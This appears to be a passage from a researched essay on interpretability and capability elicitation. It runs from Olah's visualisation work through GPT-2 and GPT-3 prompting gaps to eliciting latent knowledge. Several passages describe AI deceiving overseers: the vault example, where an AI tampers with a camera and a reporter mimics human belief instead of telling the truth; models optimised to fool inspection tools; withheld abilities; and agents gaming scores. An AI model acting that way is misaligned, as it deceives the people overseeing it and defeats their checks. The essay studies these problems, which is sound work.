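Both attitudes appear in the articles that Olah and his co-authors had published over the previous four years, though safety came into them slowly.

Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, showed the public what image classifiers had learned by running them in reverse. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Here the researchers held the weights fixed and adjusted the image, starting from random noise:

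x (new) = x (old) + η × ∂a/∂x

where x is the image, a is the network's response to it (its score for "banana", for instance) and η is a small step size. This did not work well until they also required the image to have some of the statistics of a photograph, such as neighbouring pixels that tend to be alike.

When Mordvintsev and colleagues had one network generate images of dumbbells, every image included a muscular arm. They guessed that the network's training pictures had never shown a dumbbell without somebody holding it, and wrote that visualisation can help people correct "these kinds of training mishaps". They were also surprised that networks trained only to tell images apart held much of the information needed to generate them, and wondered whether artists could use this ability. They did not mention AI safety when discussing either finding.

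By 2018 the discussion included safety. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* says that a network may learn abstractions that "appear alien to us" and that we have no words for. The paper treats this mainly as a reason to label features with pictures instead of names. It expresses more concern about training with human feedback. A model might make decisions in a way that has bad consequences, but if those consequences never occur during training, a person who judges only its answers would find nothing to object to. Feedback on the decision process might solve this, though the paper warns that a model optimised to look right in the inspection tool could mislead its makers.

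The authors close the article by hoping for "fair, safe, and aligned AI systems", and in the acknowledgements they thank Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, among others, for conversations about interpretability and safety. However, their worry about hidden decision processes is general, and they do not derive it from the floppy-ear detectors or anything else they had found.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, connected particular finds most closely to the hazards of deploying a network. They wanted an overview of everything one layer of GoogLeNet could represent. They ran a million images through the network and, for each image, recorded how strongly every neuron in the layer responded at one random spot. A program then placed the records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. They divided the map into a grid, averaged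 the records in each square, and generated a picture for each square that would produce its average.

The researchers could also map what distinguishes two classes, and some of these maps showed odd associations. Noodles counted as evidence for a wok rather than a frying pan. A shiny metal shape that the network associated with steam locomotives counted as evidence for a scuba diver rather than a snorkeller, apparently because it looks like an air tank. Something like a baseball counted as evidence for a great white shark rather than a grey whale, and the researchers concluded that one detector responded to both the ball's red stitching and a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

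The researchers tested these readings by pasting small pictures into photographs. When they added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark, and when they added a larger one, it classified it as a baseball. Across ten such patches, each tried on 1,000 images, the network switched to the intended wrong answer about two times in five, or about half the time if the researchers could choose the best corner for the patch. Patches optimised by computer to fool a network work far more reliably, but the researchers had designed theirs by reading a map, which had revealed the weaknesses "before we knew to look for them".

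The noodles are an ordinary case of dataset bias, since the training collection probably had more noodles in woks than in frying pans. The baseball confusion, by contrast, arose because the network had reused one detector for two things that look alike. This explanation doesn't require sharks and baseballs to have appeared together in the training photographs, so collecting the data carefully would not have prevented the confusion, and inspecting the data would not have predicted it. Someone could discover it only by examining the detector or happening to try a baseball.

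Google and OpenAI each published a shorter post about the work. Carter (2019), in a Google post also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, described the baseball as a sign of a "shortcut" and noted that such systems learn essential details during automated training, which can leave their workings a mystery. That post does not discuss safety, but in OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases*, Olah and Ludwig Schubert wrote that poor understanding of networks makes it harder to audit them and, where the stakes are high, to ensure they are safe. They added that people can use an atlas to discover "unanticipated issues in neural networks", and gave the example of the noodles, which fooled the network 45% of the time. They compared this with errors of fairness and bias, because the network had picked up on something correlated with the right answer that does not cause it.

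That passage meets the test for an unforeseen-contents warning because the researchers name a discovery, treat it as typical of what inspection can reveal in networks, and give safety as a reason to care. The passage is only a few sentences long, and the researchers go on to say that the results had made them more optimistic about understanding vision models. Unlike the pneumonia researchers of the 1990s with the asthma rule, they did not take the noodles as a reason to stop using such networks.

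### Clearer up to human level, alien beyond it

Olah's proposals depend on people being able to understand what they find. He compared fully understanding a network to turning a compiled program back into code that people could read, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system. Wei Dai, a commenter, asked what it would mean for such code to be faithful to the network. Gabriel Goh of the Clarity team answered that the code should be able to replace the network with no loss of accuracy, and said the team was attempting this with a fairly sophisticated vision model.

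Olah drew a curve to show how he expected the difficulty of interpreting models to change as they became more powerful. Very simple models, such as those that add up a few weighted factors, are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes instead. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. As evidence, Olah pointed out that GoogLeNet is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker image classifier. He expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human level. Beyond that, he expected their concepts to stay sharp but become increasingly alien and harder for people to grasp.

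If the curve is right, auditing should work best for systems about as capable as people. Hubinger suspected that the curve falls at the end only because human inspectors are limited, and that inspectors with AI assistance might keep up.

Rohin Shah, who writes the *Alignment Newsletter*, had independently reached much the same view and was more hopeful about it. In an interview before Hubinger's post appeared, he guessed that AI systems would become easier to interpret as they came to use human concepts. He too expected better and stranger concepts eventually, but thought that a system ten times as intelligent as people would probably still use concepts people could understand. He thought people could therefore oversee such systems and give them the problem of still stronger ones. Shah later said that his optimism rested mostly on other grounds, chiefly his expectation that researchers would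 see problems coming and fix them.

### Filan's objections

Daniel Filan, another safety researcher, reviewed *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* about a year after it came out. Filan accepted auditing, deliberate design and feedback as good reasons to work on interpretability, and wanted to know how often the auditors had won their game. Filan was unsure whether anyone could understand powerful systems at all, and thought the curve was the post's only argument that this was possible.

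Filan considered the evidence for the curve weak. The concepts of better classifiers look close to human ones, but it is hard to reason about them with confidence until somebody knows how the network constructs them. When researchers search widely enough for the image that most activates a neuron, they get bizarre, unrecognizable pictures, which suggests that they have not understood what the neuron represents.

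Filan also pointed out that a concept can be easy to understand and still hard to find. People's concepts make sense to other people, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the wiring and chemistry of a brain. This seems to me the most damaging objection, because it applies even if the curve is correct.

A network could have ordinary concepts that its inspectors never find. Olah's team had by then begun publishing accounts of how small parts of a vision model work, but they had examined the neurons and weights by hand, and Filan did not expect this method to scale.

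Olah had conceded in 2019 that it was reasonable to worry that methods developed on vision models would fail on language models, on systems that plan, or on very large networks. But he recalled that in 2013 many people had thought vision models were impossible to understand.

Filan used Go to test microscope AI. For a couple of years, players had had access to free programs stronger than AlphaGo. Players had changed their views about which corner sequences are good, and they used the programs' estimates of who was winning to review their games. Both relied only on the programs' outputs. Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by examining the programs' internals. Nobody even seemed to know whether the programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame, the one part of Go that people have worked out well enough to check. Filan acknowledged that this might be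 for lack of trying.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) examined a program that had become stronger than any human by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Probes could still recover many human chess concepts from its internal values. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) then searched AlphaZero for concepts that do not appear in human games. The researchers kept only those they could teach to another AI, turned them into puzzles, and gave the puzzles to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four improved after studying them.

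This is a small but real success for microscope AI, and it answers part of Filan's objection. However, the study had only four players, and they also saw some of the program's own analysis of the positions, so they were not learning from its internals alone. Together, the two studies also suggest that, at least in chess, a system's concepts do not become alien as soon as it passes human level. AlphaZero had many familiar concepts and some new ones that experts could learn with effort, which is roughly what Olah had hoped for from AlphaGo.

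### Tests of the predicted curve

The rising part of the curve relies on the assumption, stated explicitly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), that all neural systems develop the same concepts with enough scale. If that is true, the gap between human and machine concepts should matter less as models grow. The paper also cites evidence that people and machines do not necessarily share concepts.

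*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023), the first large test, found no rise in interpretability across nine vision models, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to one with 89 million. Participants saw example images that strongly or weakly activated a unit, then picked which of two new images would activate it more, giving more than 130,000 answers in total. When the examples were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

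Olah and his colleagues had done much of their work on GoogLeNet, and in 2018 they had remarked that its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They may have generalised from a lucky case. But the experiment did not include AlexNet among its nine models, so it did not test the comparison on which Olah had based the curve.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the 2023 task. When they replaced the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones, participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one model and 53.6% for another. Evidently, people could often get the answer by elimination, more easily for some models than for others.

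Their own experiment removed that possibility. They used a method that looks for directions that should each stand for a single concept, instead of relying on individual neurons. Participants studied images that activated a feature, then either clicked where they expected to find it in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, a score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

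| Model | What it learned from | Clicking score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

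The last four are foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. All four were harder to interpret than ViT-B, an older kind of model of the same size, although they classify images more accurately. Colin and colleagues conclude that interpretability is unrelated to capability. Six models are too few to establish that, but the results don't support the idea that better vision models are easier to interpret.

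They suggest that foundation models may owe part of their performance to "superhuman" features that people cannot easily understand. A defender of Olah's curve could take this as support and say that these models are already past the peak. But then the curve can fit either a rise or a fall, unless someone decides in advance what counts as human level for a system that surpasses people at some visual tasks and not at others.

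Outside vision, the evidence is more favourable but less direct. *Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) reports that researchers can recover more features from a larger music model, and that its layers have more distinct roles. However, the additional features are not necessarily clearer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that four measures of interpretability improved as computing power grew a thousandfold. These language models had an architecture designed to keep their concepts readable, so the result shows that such a design can still work at larger scales, but it doesn't show that ordinary models become clearer as they grow.

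DINOv3's results also suggest that a model's design affects how well people can understand its features. DINOv3 is among the most capable of the six vision models and scored well above DINOv2 on the clicking task, perhaps because its training objective encourages features that respond to small, definite regions of an image. Across the six models, the more concentrated a model's features were, the better people understood them.

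Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model on which they clicked least accurately and agreed least about what they were seeing. An auditor who relied on that confidence could approve a network after misreading what it had learned.

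## Capability elicitation and how far the early cases resemble it

Olah's auditors wanted to know what a network had learned, whatever that turned out to be. People who test today's language models usually start with a specific task, such as finding flaws in software, and try to establish how well a model can perform it when used skillfully. If the model does poorly at first, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have asked for it in the right way.

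### The best score anyone has obtained

Let s(m) be a model's score on a task when people use method m. A method might be a particular prompt, a set of worked examples, some further training on the task (fine-tuning) or access to a tool such as a calculator. If M is a stated set of methods that includes ordinary use, then

elicited capability = max over m in M of s(m)

elicitation gap = elicited capability − s(ordinary use)

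Suppose a model answers 40% of a set of chemistry questions when simply asked, 55% when the prompt includes worked examples, and 52% after a little fine-tuning. Its elicited capability is 55% and the gap is 15 points. If a later prompt gets 70%, the elicited capability becomes 70%, although the model has not changed. Adding methods to M can raise the maximum but not lower it, so any measured value is a lower bound on what the model can do. *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) pictures this as an inner region that grows as people find better methods, and proposes reporting how far it lies from an outer limit. The outer limit is harder to find, because successes alone cannot establish it.

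The lower bound holds only if people measure it carefully. Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each getting half of 100 questions right on average, with independent chance errors of about five points. The best of the ten will typically score about 58%, and the extra eight points are luck. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another. The set M also needs a limit on training, since engineers could teach a model a skill it never had with enough fine-tuning. Even a careful search for better prompts could miss an ability that a model might be withholding.

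### GPT-2 and GPT-3

The gap became hard to ignore in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word in 8 million web pages. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) tested it on tasks it had not been separately trained to do. To get a summary of a news article, they added "TL;DR:" at the end, short for "too long; didn't read", which people online put before a short version. The summaries scored 21.40 on an average of three measures of overlap with human-written ones, compared with 15.03 without the hint. The hint made a large difference, but GPT-2 was still a very poor summariser, since three sentences picked at random from the article scored 20.98.

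GPT-2 could also translate a little French, which surprised OpenAI's researchers because they had deliberately removed pages in other languages from the training data. When they checked, they found about 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes of text, some 500 times less than earlier work on learning translation without paired texts had used. GPT-2 scored 11.5 on a standard measure of French-to-English translation, far below the 33.5 of the best system trained without paired texts. This is a better example of something unforeseen in a network than OpenAI's 2017 sentiment neuron, because the researchers had tried to keep French out, whereas they had gone looking for sentiment.

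LAMBADA, a test in which a model reads a passage and supplies its last word, shows how much a score can depend on how the model is tested. GPT-2 was right 52.66% of the time, and most of its mistakes were words that could have continued the passage but not ended it. Nothing in the input indicated that the missing word had to end the sentence. When the researchers blocked very common words that rarely end a sentence, accuracy rose to 63.24%. The GPT-2 paper describes its results as a baseline and says "it is not clear where the ceiling is with finetuning".

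The following year, OpenAI included the comparison of methods in its tests of GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave the model each task with no worked examples, with one, and with as many as would fit in the prompt, usually 10 to 100, without changing its weights. Where separate data were available, they used one set to choose the number of examples and another to get the score they reported. If giving no examples counts as ordinary use, the gaps in percentage points are as follows.

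| Test | No examples | One example | Several examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 27.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 15.3 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | 10.2 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 6.9 |
| HellaSwag (best ending) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% | 0.4 |

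On LAMBADA, each example was a sentence with a blank at the end, followed by the missing word. GPT-3 did worse with one example than with none, perhaps because it needed several to recognise the pattern. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so someone who chose a method by testing it on a small, cheap model would have chosen the wrong one for GPT-3.

Brown and colleagues left open whether the examples taught GPT-3 these tasks or only showed it which task to do, though they suggested that WebQuestions gained so much because its questions or the style of its answers were unfamiliar. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) argues that GPT-3 was often not learning the task from the examples, since well-chosen prompts without examples could work as well as or better than prompts with them. On that view, GPT-3 already had the ability, and the examples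 helped it identify what the user wanted.

OpenAI was concerned about misuse when it announced GPT-2, and at first withheld the full model. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports surprising results obtained "simply by prompting the trained model in the right way". But the dangers it lists, such as fake news and automated spam, come from GPT-2's fluent writing and not from the abilities that prompting had revealed. The post also warns that research on text, images and sound might together unlock "as-yet-unanticipated capabilities" for malicious people. This comes close to warning that a trained model may have abilities nobody foresaw, but it concerns what people might do by combining technologies.

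### How large the gap can be

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare the benefits of different methods. Ten points on a mathematics test may be worth more or less than ten points on a reading test, so they converted each improvement into the amount of extra training that would have produced it. If a model trained with computing power C performs as well with the new method as a model trained with C′ performs without it, the gain is

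C′ / C

Most of the methods whose effect could be measured improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training would, and some matched a more than twentyfold increase. Asking a model to reason step by step was worth more than a ninefold increase on many tests. It required no further training, though running the model took about ten times as much computation. Methods that did need fine-tuning typically added less than 1% to the original training cost.

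Davidson and colleagues took these figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. A method that helps with arithmetic may not help with other tasks, whereas more training tends to help with most of them. Still, they thought it was hard to judge whether a model is safe to release, because many people can afford to improve a model once they have access to it. Developers may therefore need a "safety buffer", with precautions that start before the model reaches a dangerous level in tests.

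Some of these improvements are not elicitation in a strict sense. Toolformer, one system in the survey, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests after learning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Because the search engine contains facts that the model does not, the resulting score should not count as evidence of what training put into the model. It measures what a user could achieve with the model and its tools together, which may be the right thing for a safety evaluator to measure.

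Measurements from 2026 show that the gap still exists in recent models and that its size varies. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), an agent based on Claude 4.7 Opus attempted 160 tasks that tested execution and 160 that tested how it handled ambiguity, all in Spanish, with three tries at each. On the execution tasks, it succeeded in 70.4% of single attempts and solved 84.4% of the tasks at least once in three tries. On the ambiguity tasks, the figures were 49.3% and 68.8%. Allowing three tries instead of one therefore raised the success rate by 14 and 19.5 percentage points. This counts as elicitation only if someone can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker usually could.

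More attempts would probably add less and less. If every execution task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, three tries would have succeeded on

1 − (1 − 0.704)³ ≈ 97%

of them. The actual figure was 13 points lower, so there were some tasks on which the agent failed consistently.

Prompting a model can also fail to reveal what it knows. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tests a model's command of a language in two ways, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to text and by asking it in a prompt. For Google's Gemma 3 models before any training to follow instructions, using probabilities was 47.3 points more accurate than prompting in the best-resourced languages at 1 billion weights, but only 7.0 points more accurate at 27 billion. Brown and colleagues had found something like the opposite with GPT-3, which often gained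 more from worked examples as its size increased. Both results can be right because they compare different methods. Larger models may need less help to understand a question and still benefit more from good examples.

The answer format can even determine whether a result is a gain or a loss. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that fine-tuning appeared to lower a model's score on common-sense questions by 3.0 points, in all 12 versions tested. When the researchers repeated the same 300 questions and asked for only the letter of the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. These differences amount to about nine and five answers, respectively. The letter-only format worked poorly on logic questions, where it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

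All of these tests involved harmless skills rather than dangerous abilities, but they show why a safety buffer is hard to set. A developer cannot add a standard number of points to a disappointing score when the gap might be less than one point or more than forty.

### Eliciting knowledge when nobody has the answers

Evaluators can score a model only if they know the right answers or can at least recognise success. Sometimes the model is better at a task than the people who supply its examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) examines one such task, for which five people labelled 48 training examples and another 100 for testing. Prompts that used their labels failed to bring out the model's full ability, and so did the developer's commercial training. The researchers did better with a method that needs no human labels and looks for answers that are consistent with one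 another. For example, if the model judges that A beats B, it must not also judge that B beats A. The researchers could confirm the improvement because they knew the correct answers from another source.

In 2020 Paul Christiano described inaccessible information, which a model may use to make good predictions although nobody can train it directly to report it. For example, a model that predicts what a person will say may represent what that person is thinking. People can check the prediction against what the person says, but they cannot check a report of the person's thoughts. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives the example of a civilisation that has invented machine learning but not Newton's mechanics. It could train a network to predict the planets' movements very accurately and still be unable to extract an explanation from the network.

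Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, turned this into a precise problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's equipment. It considers many sequences of actions, predicts what the security camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. Since the AI can predict what the camera will show after tampering, it presumably represents the tampering somewhere, and the task is to make it tell people.

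The obvious approach is to add a second output to the model, called a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can label only cases that they understand, so they train it on those and hope that it will answer honestly about the rest. But at least two kinds of reporter would pass this training:

- A direct translator converts what the model represents into human terms. If the model keeps track of what is at every position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
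- A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in every case that people can judge correctly, so training on those cases doesn't favor the honest translator. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the translator reports it, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Mistakes in the labels favor the simulator, because it reproduces them and the translator does not. Adding cameras might help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues did not want safety to depend on people installing sensors faster than an AI could find ways to fool the sensors.

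This is the same logical problem as in the tank story, with honesty in place of tanks and human belief in place of the weather. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, describes the core difficulty as learning to map an AI's model of the world onto a human's. Christiano and colleagues simplified both models into networks of linked probabilities. They acknowledged that real systems would be messier, but argued that a method that failed in the simple case could hardly be relied on in the messy one. That argument is reasonable if the aim is a worst-case guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce the human simulator.

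The elicitation gap measures performance, and it has no obvious counterpart for knowledge that people cannot check. In the vault example, the dishonest reporter would get a perfect score on every test people could set.

### Did the classifier find sentiment or supply it?

The sentiment neuron belongs on the performance side, since people can judge whether a review is favourable. OpenAI's 2017 network was ordinarily used to predict the next character, not to classify reviews, so strictly speaking it had no ordinary score for sentiment. If we count the lack of an answer as guessing, its score was 50%, about 42 points below the fitted classifier's 91.8% on the Stanford sentences. Most of this gap comes from the assumption that the network would have guessed.

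Fitting a classifier to labelled sentences was itself a form of training, and the classifier, which had 4,097 adjustable numbers, might have learned some of the task from the labels. Even a network with random weights produces different values for different sentences, and those values can preserve a good deal of information about which words the sentences contain. A classifier could then learn from the labels that sentences containing "dreadful" are usually unfavourable, even though the network had learned nothing.

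Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, fed sentences through three kinds of random, untrained system with 4,096 outputs and trained only a classifier on top. On the Stanford sentences, these systems scored between 81.5% and 83.0%. SkipThought, a system trained for about a month, scored 82.9%. It would therefore be largely wrong to credit SkipThought's score to what it learned about sentences.

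OpenAI's network scored about nine points more than the best random system, so its training evidently contributed something, but the gap is not a fair estimate of how much. OpenAI's network started from single characters, while Wieting and Kiela started from word vectors that already contained information about meaning from earlier training. Combining those vectors without a random network scored 80.0%. The right comparison would be with an untrained copy of OpenAI's network using the same classifier, but neither OpenAI nor Donnelly and Roegiest reported that result.

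The random units in Donnelly and Roegiest's experiment can't fill this gap, because they came from the trained network. The experiment tested whether information about sentiment was concentrated in one unit, not whether training had put it there. They also removed units one by one, starting with those that had the largest weights in the full classifier, and accuracy fell to the sentiment unit's level only when about 100 of the 4,096 remained. Training may have spread information about sentiment through the whole network, or almost any 100 units may retain enough information about the words for a classifier to learn the rest from labels.

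The best evidence that the network already had the ability is how few labels were needed to bring it out. OpenAI matched an older system using 11 labeled sentences. Those labels carry at most 11 bits of information, less than the 12 needed to identify one unit out of 4,096. So few labels could indicate which end of an already prominent difference was positive, but they could not teach a classifier what praise looks like in English.

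Overwriting the sentiment unit gave the network even less outside help, since a single number could not contain the skill of writing a complaint. The few published samples are hard to explain unless the network had itself learned the difference between praise and complaint. Similarly, GPT-2's summaries of articles followed by "TL;DR:" are good evidence that it had already learned to summarize, because those few characters could not have taught it how. Summaries produced after thousands of rounds of fine-tuning would be much weaker evidence, because the fine-tuning could have taught the skill.

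Researchers can also test a method on something the model could not have learned beforehand. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a test in which the preferred poem in each pair was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model was prompted only to pick the better poem. The method failed, as it should have, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry favours poems that mention the sun. This failure strengthens the case that the method's successes on other tasks are elicitation. A classifier trained on human labels would not pass this check, because it would quickly learn to look for the word "sun".

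The same uncertainty affects recent work. *Structured but Silent* (2026) compares what probes can read from four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion weights, with the models' own answers about which abilities a user's request calls for. The probes reveal information that is missing from the answers. The paper cautions that other prompts or training might elicit it, and that the experiments do not establish whether the models use this information when they choose a tool. In 2017 OpenAI did test whether its model used the information it had found, by changing the unit and observing the output.

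I think the classifier mostly drew out an ability that training had produced, and that the 42-point gap overstates it. The sentiment neuron is a fair early example of elicitation, although the researchers did not use the term and were not testing whether the network was dangerous.

### Shortcuts, biases and adversarial examples

The other early discoveries fit the definition less well.

| Case | Ordinary use | What researchers did | What they found |
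|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neuron | Predicting characters | Fitted a classifier and overwrote a unit | A hidden ability |
| Pneumonia shortcut | Reading X-rays from familiar hospitals | Tried X-rays from elsewhere | A hidden defect |
| Word embeddings | Comparing the meanings of words | Measured associations with men and women | A disposition |
| Adversarial examples | Classifying ordinary photographs | Searched for small harmful changes | A hidden defect |

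A shortcut makes a system look better in ordinary use than it will look elsewhere. The pneumonia network's best score was its score at the hospitals that supplied its training images, so on the definition above it had no elicitation gap. The useful number for such a system is its lowest score over a stated set of conditions K:

worst score = min over k in K of s(k)

A search for failures records the worst performance found so far, and testing more conditions can only lower that number. It therefore gives an upper bound on how well a model does at its worst, while elicitation gives a lower bound on the best the model can do. An incomplete search of either kind makes the system look safer than it is, either less able to do harm or more reliable.

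The same discovery could count as an ability if the task were to identify the hospital instead of the disease. If the pneumonia network represented the hospital internally, a classifier fitted to its units could use that representation to identify the hospital, as OpenAI's classifier did with sentiment. Zech and colleagues did not try this, because they used a separate network to identify hospitals.

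Shortcuts also limit what researchers can infer from a high elicited score. GPT-2 often answered questions beginning with "who" by picking a name out of the document. Its score is a lower bound on how many such questions it can get right, but not on how well it understands documents. The difference would matter if someone relied on it with a document containing many names, where the shortcut could pick the wrong one.

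Social bias is harder to classify because it concerns what a system tends to do, not the best or worst it can do. The word embeddings' associations affected ordinary comparisons between words all along, so they were not a hidden ability that needed the right prompt to appear. They could count as an ability on a task such as estimating the share of women in an occupation, which the embeddings did well. But an employer who uses the embeddings to rank applicants needs to know how often they will favour men, which is an average over ordinary cases, not a maximum.

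The distinction matters for language models because they can produce almost anything when asked. In *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026), three models produced content that breaks normal cause and effect, such as supernatural events, in 80% to 87% of cases when explicitly asked to. This shows that they can produce such content, but the researchers warn that their counts were not meant for estimating frequency. Similarly, getting a model to write a sexist reference letter on request would show that it can write one, but would reveal little about the letters it writes for people who don't ask for sexism.

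Adversarial examples look like the opposite of elicitation, since someone searches for the input that makes a system perform worst. The sentiment network shows that the two can overlap. When Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" to each Stanford sentence, the classifier that used the units' final values failed, but one that used their average values still scored 89.13%, 37 points higher. The network had kept the information, but the usual way of reading it failed, so what looked like a defect in the network was partly a failure of elicitation.

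A larger difference between elicitation and the early discoveries is that an evaluator has to name a task before measuring anything. Nobody had named noticing copyright tags as a task for an image classifier, or receiving radio signals as a task for an evolved circuit. GPT-2's developers discovered its ability in French because they tested translation, even though they had removed the data that would have given them reason to expect it to work. Elicitation can show how strong a suspected ability is, but finding abilities that nobody suspects requires some other method.

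## Which later writers cited the early cases, and for what

From 2021, several groups warned that large models might have abilities nobody knew about. The early discoveries, from the asthma rule to the sentiment neuron, had been published by then, so these researchers could have cited them as precursors. Their reference lists help show whether they did, but the answer also depends on what counts as a precursor.

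### Three meanings of "precursor"

- An earlier instance is a case of the same problem from before the problem had a name. To establish one, somebody has to state exactly what the problem consists of and check that the old case fits. It doesn't matter whether anyone noticed at the time.
- A cause is a discovery that led people to the later work. The best evidence is a researcher who credits it. A citation is weaker evidence, because authors also cite work they came across after having the idea.
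- A later resemblance is a likeness that somebody notices only by looking back. A plausible comparison is enough to establish one, so it proves the least.

If a laboratory finds a fault without knowing that another laboratory reported it ten years earlier, the report describes an earlier instance of the fault but did not influence the later discovery. A precursor is also not necessarily a warning. The field was warned only if someone drew the lesson at the time, in a text that others could read.

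### What four papers cite

Four papers from 2021 and 2022 are good places to look for citations of the early cases, because each concerns things that models contain or can do that nobody planned. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda with a section on hazardous abilities that emerge unexpectedly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can predict a large model's overall performance but not which particular abilities it will have. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects examples of abilities found in large models but not in smaller ones. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) describes a search inside models for knowledge that does not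 always appear in their answers.

The table lists the main early cases each paper cites. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, and Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language after its release in 2016.

| Cited by | Early case | What the citation supports | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Adversarial examples (2013) | Attackers can easily make trained systems err | Robustness |
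| | Boat-racing agent (2016) | Agents exploit holes in a score | Specification gaming |
| | Tay (2016) | Systems that keep learning need protection from poisoned data | Robustness |
| | Simulated organisms that "played dead" (2018) | Systems can develop covert behaviour | Emergence |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Racial bias in COMPAS (2016 and 2018) | Models can gain an unforeseen ability and use it in a biased way | Emergence |
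| | Tay (2016) | Releasing a model can cause harm | Deployment |
| | Steady improvement with size (2017) | Developers can predict general performance | Success of scaling |
| | What the language model BERT attends to (2019) | Inspecting models might explain sudden jumps in ability | Interpretability |
| | Bias in commercial AI products (2019) | Governments should support audits | Auditing |
| Wei and colleagues | Word clusters (2004) and learning from partly labelled text (2005) | Emergent abilities may be older than large models | Emergence |
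| | GPT-2 (2019) | Prompting existed before GPT-3 | Elicitation |
| | Gender bias in language data (2017) | Social bias can change as models grow | Social bias |
| Burns and colleagues | Gender in word embeddings (2016) | An older method resembles one of theirs | Elicitation |

Only two of these citations concern elicitation, and neither presents the early case as a warning. Wei and colleagues mention GPT-2 in a footnote about where prompting came from, and Burns and colleagues refer to word embeddings in an appendix about technique.

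None of the four reference lists includes the sentiment neuron, the asthma rule, the hospital X-rays, the horse photographs or the 2020 paper that introduced the name "shortcut learning". Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2017 network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, but as an example of AI in a high-stakes setting. They don't cite Zech and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that such networks can exploit differences between hospitals.

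Some of these absences have innocent explanations. Hendrycks and colleagues say they strongly support fairness research but leave it out to limit their scope, much as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016. The sample is also small, and its four papers are not fully independent, since Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote two of them.

Some later writers left out early cases they knew about. Jack Clark co-wrote OpenAI's post about the sentiment neuron. Five years later he, Ganguli and Dario Amodei wrote the text of *Predictability and Surprise*, which does not mention it. The paper also omits the boat in the lagoon, which Clark and Amodei had written about in another OpenAI post.

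Ganguli and colleagues most likely left out the neuron because it would not have supported their argument, which is largely about size. OpenAI's 2017 result did not compare small networks with large ones. GPT-3 was a much better example. Models with fewer than 6 billion weights added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion.

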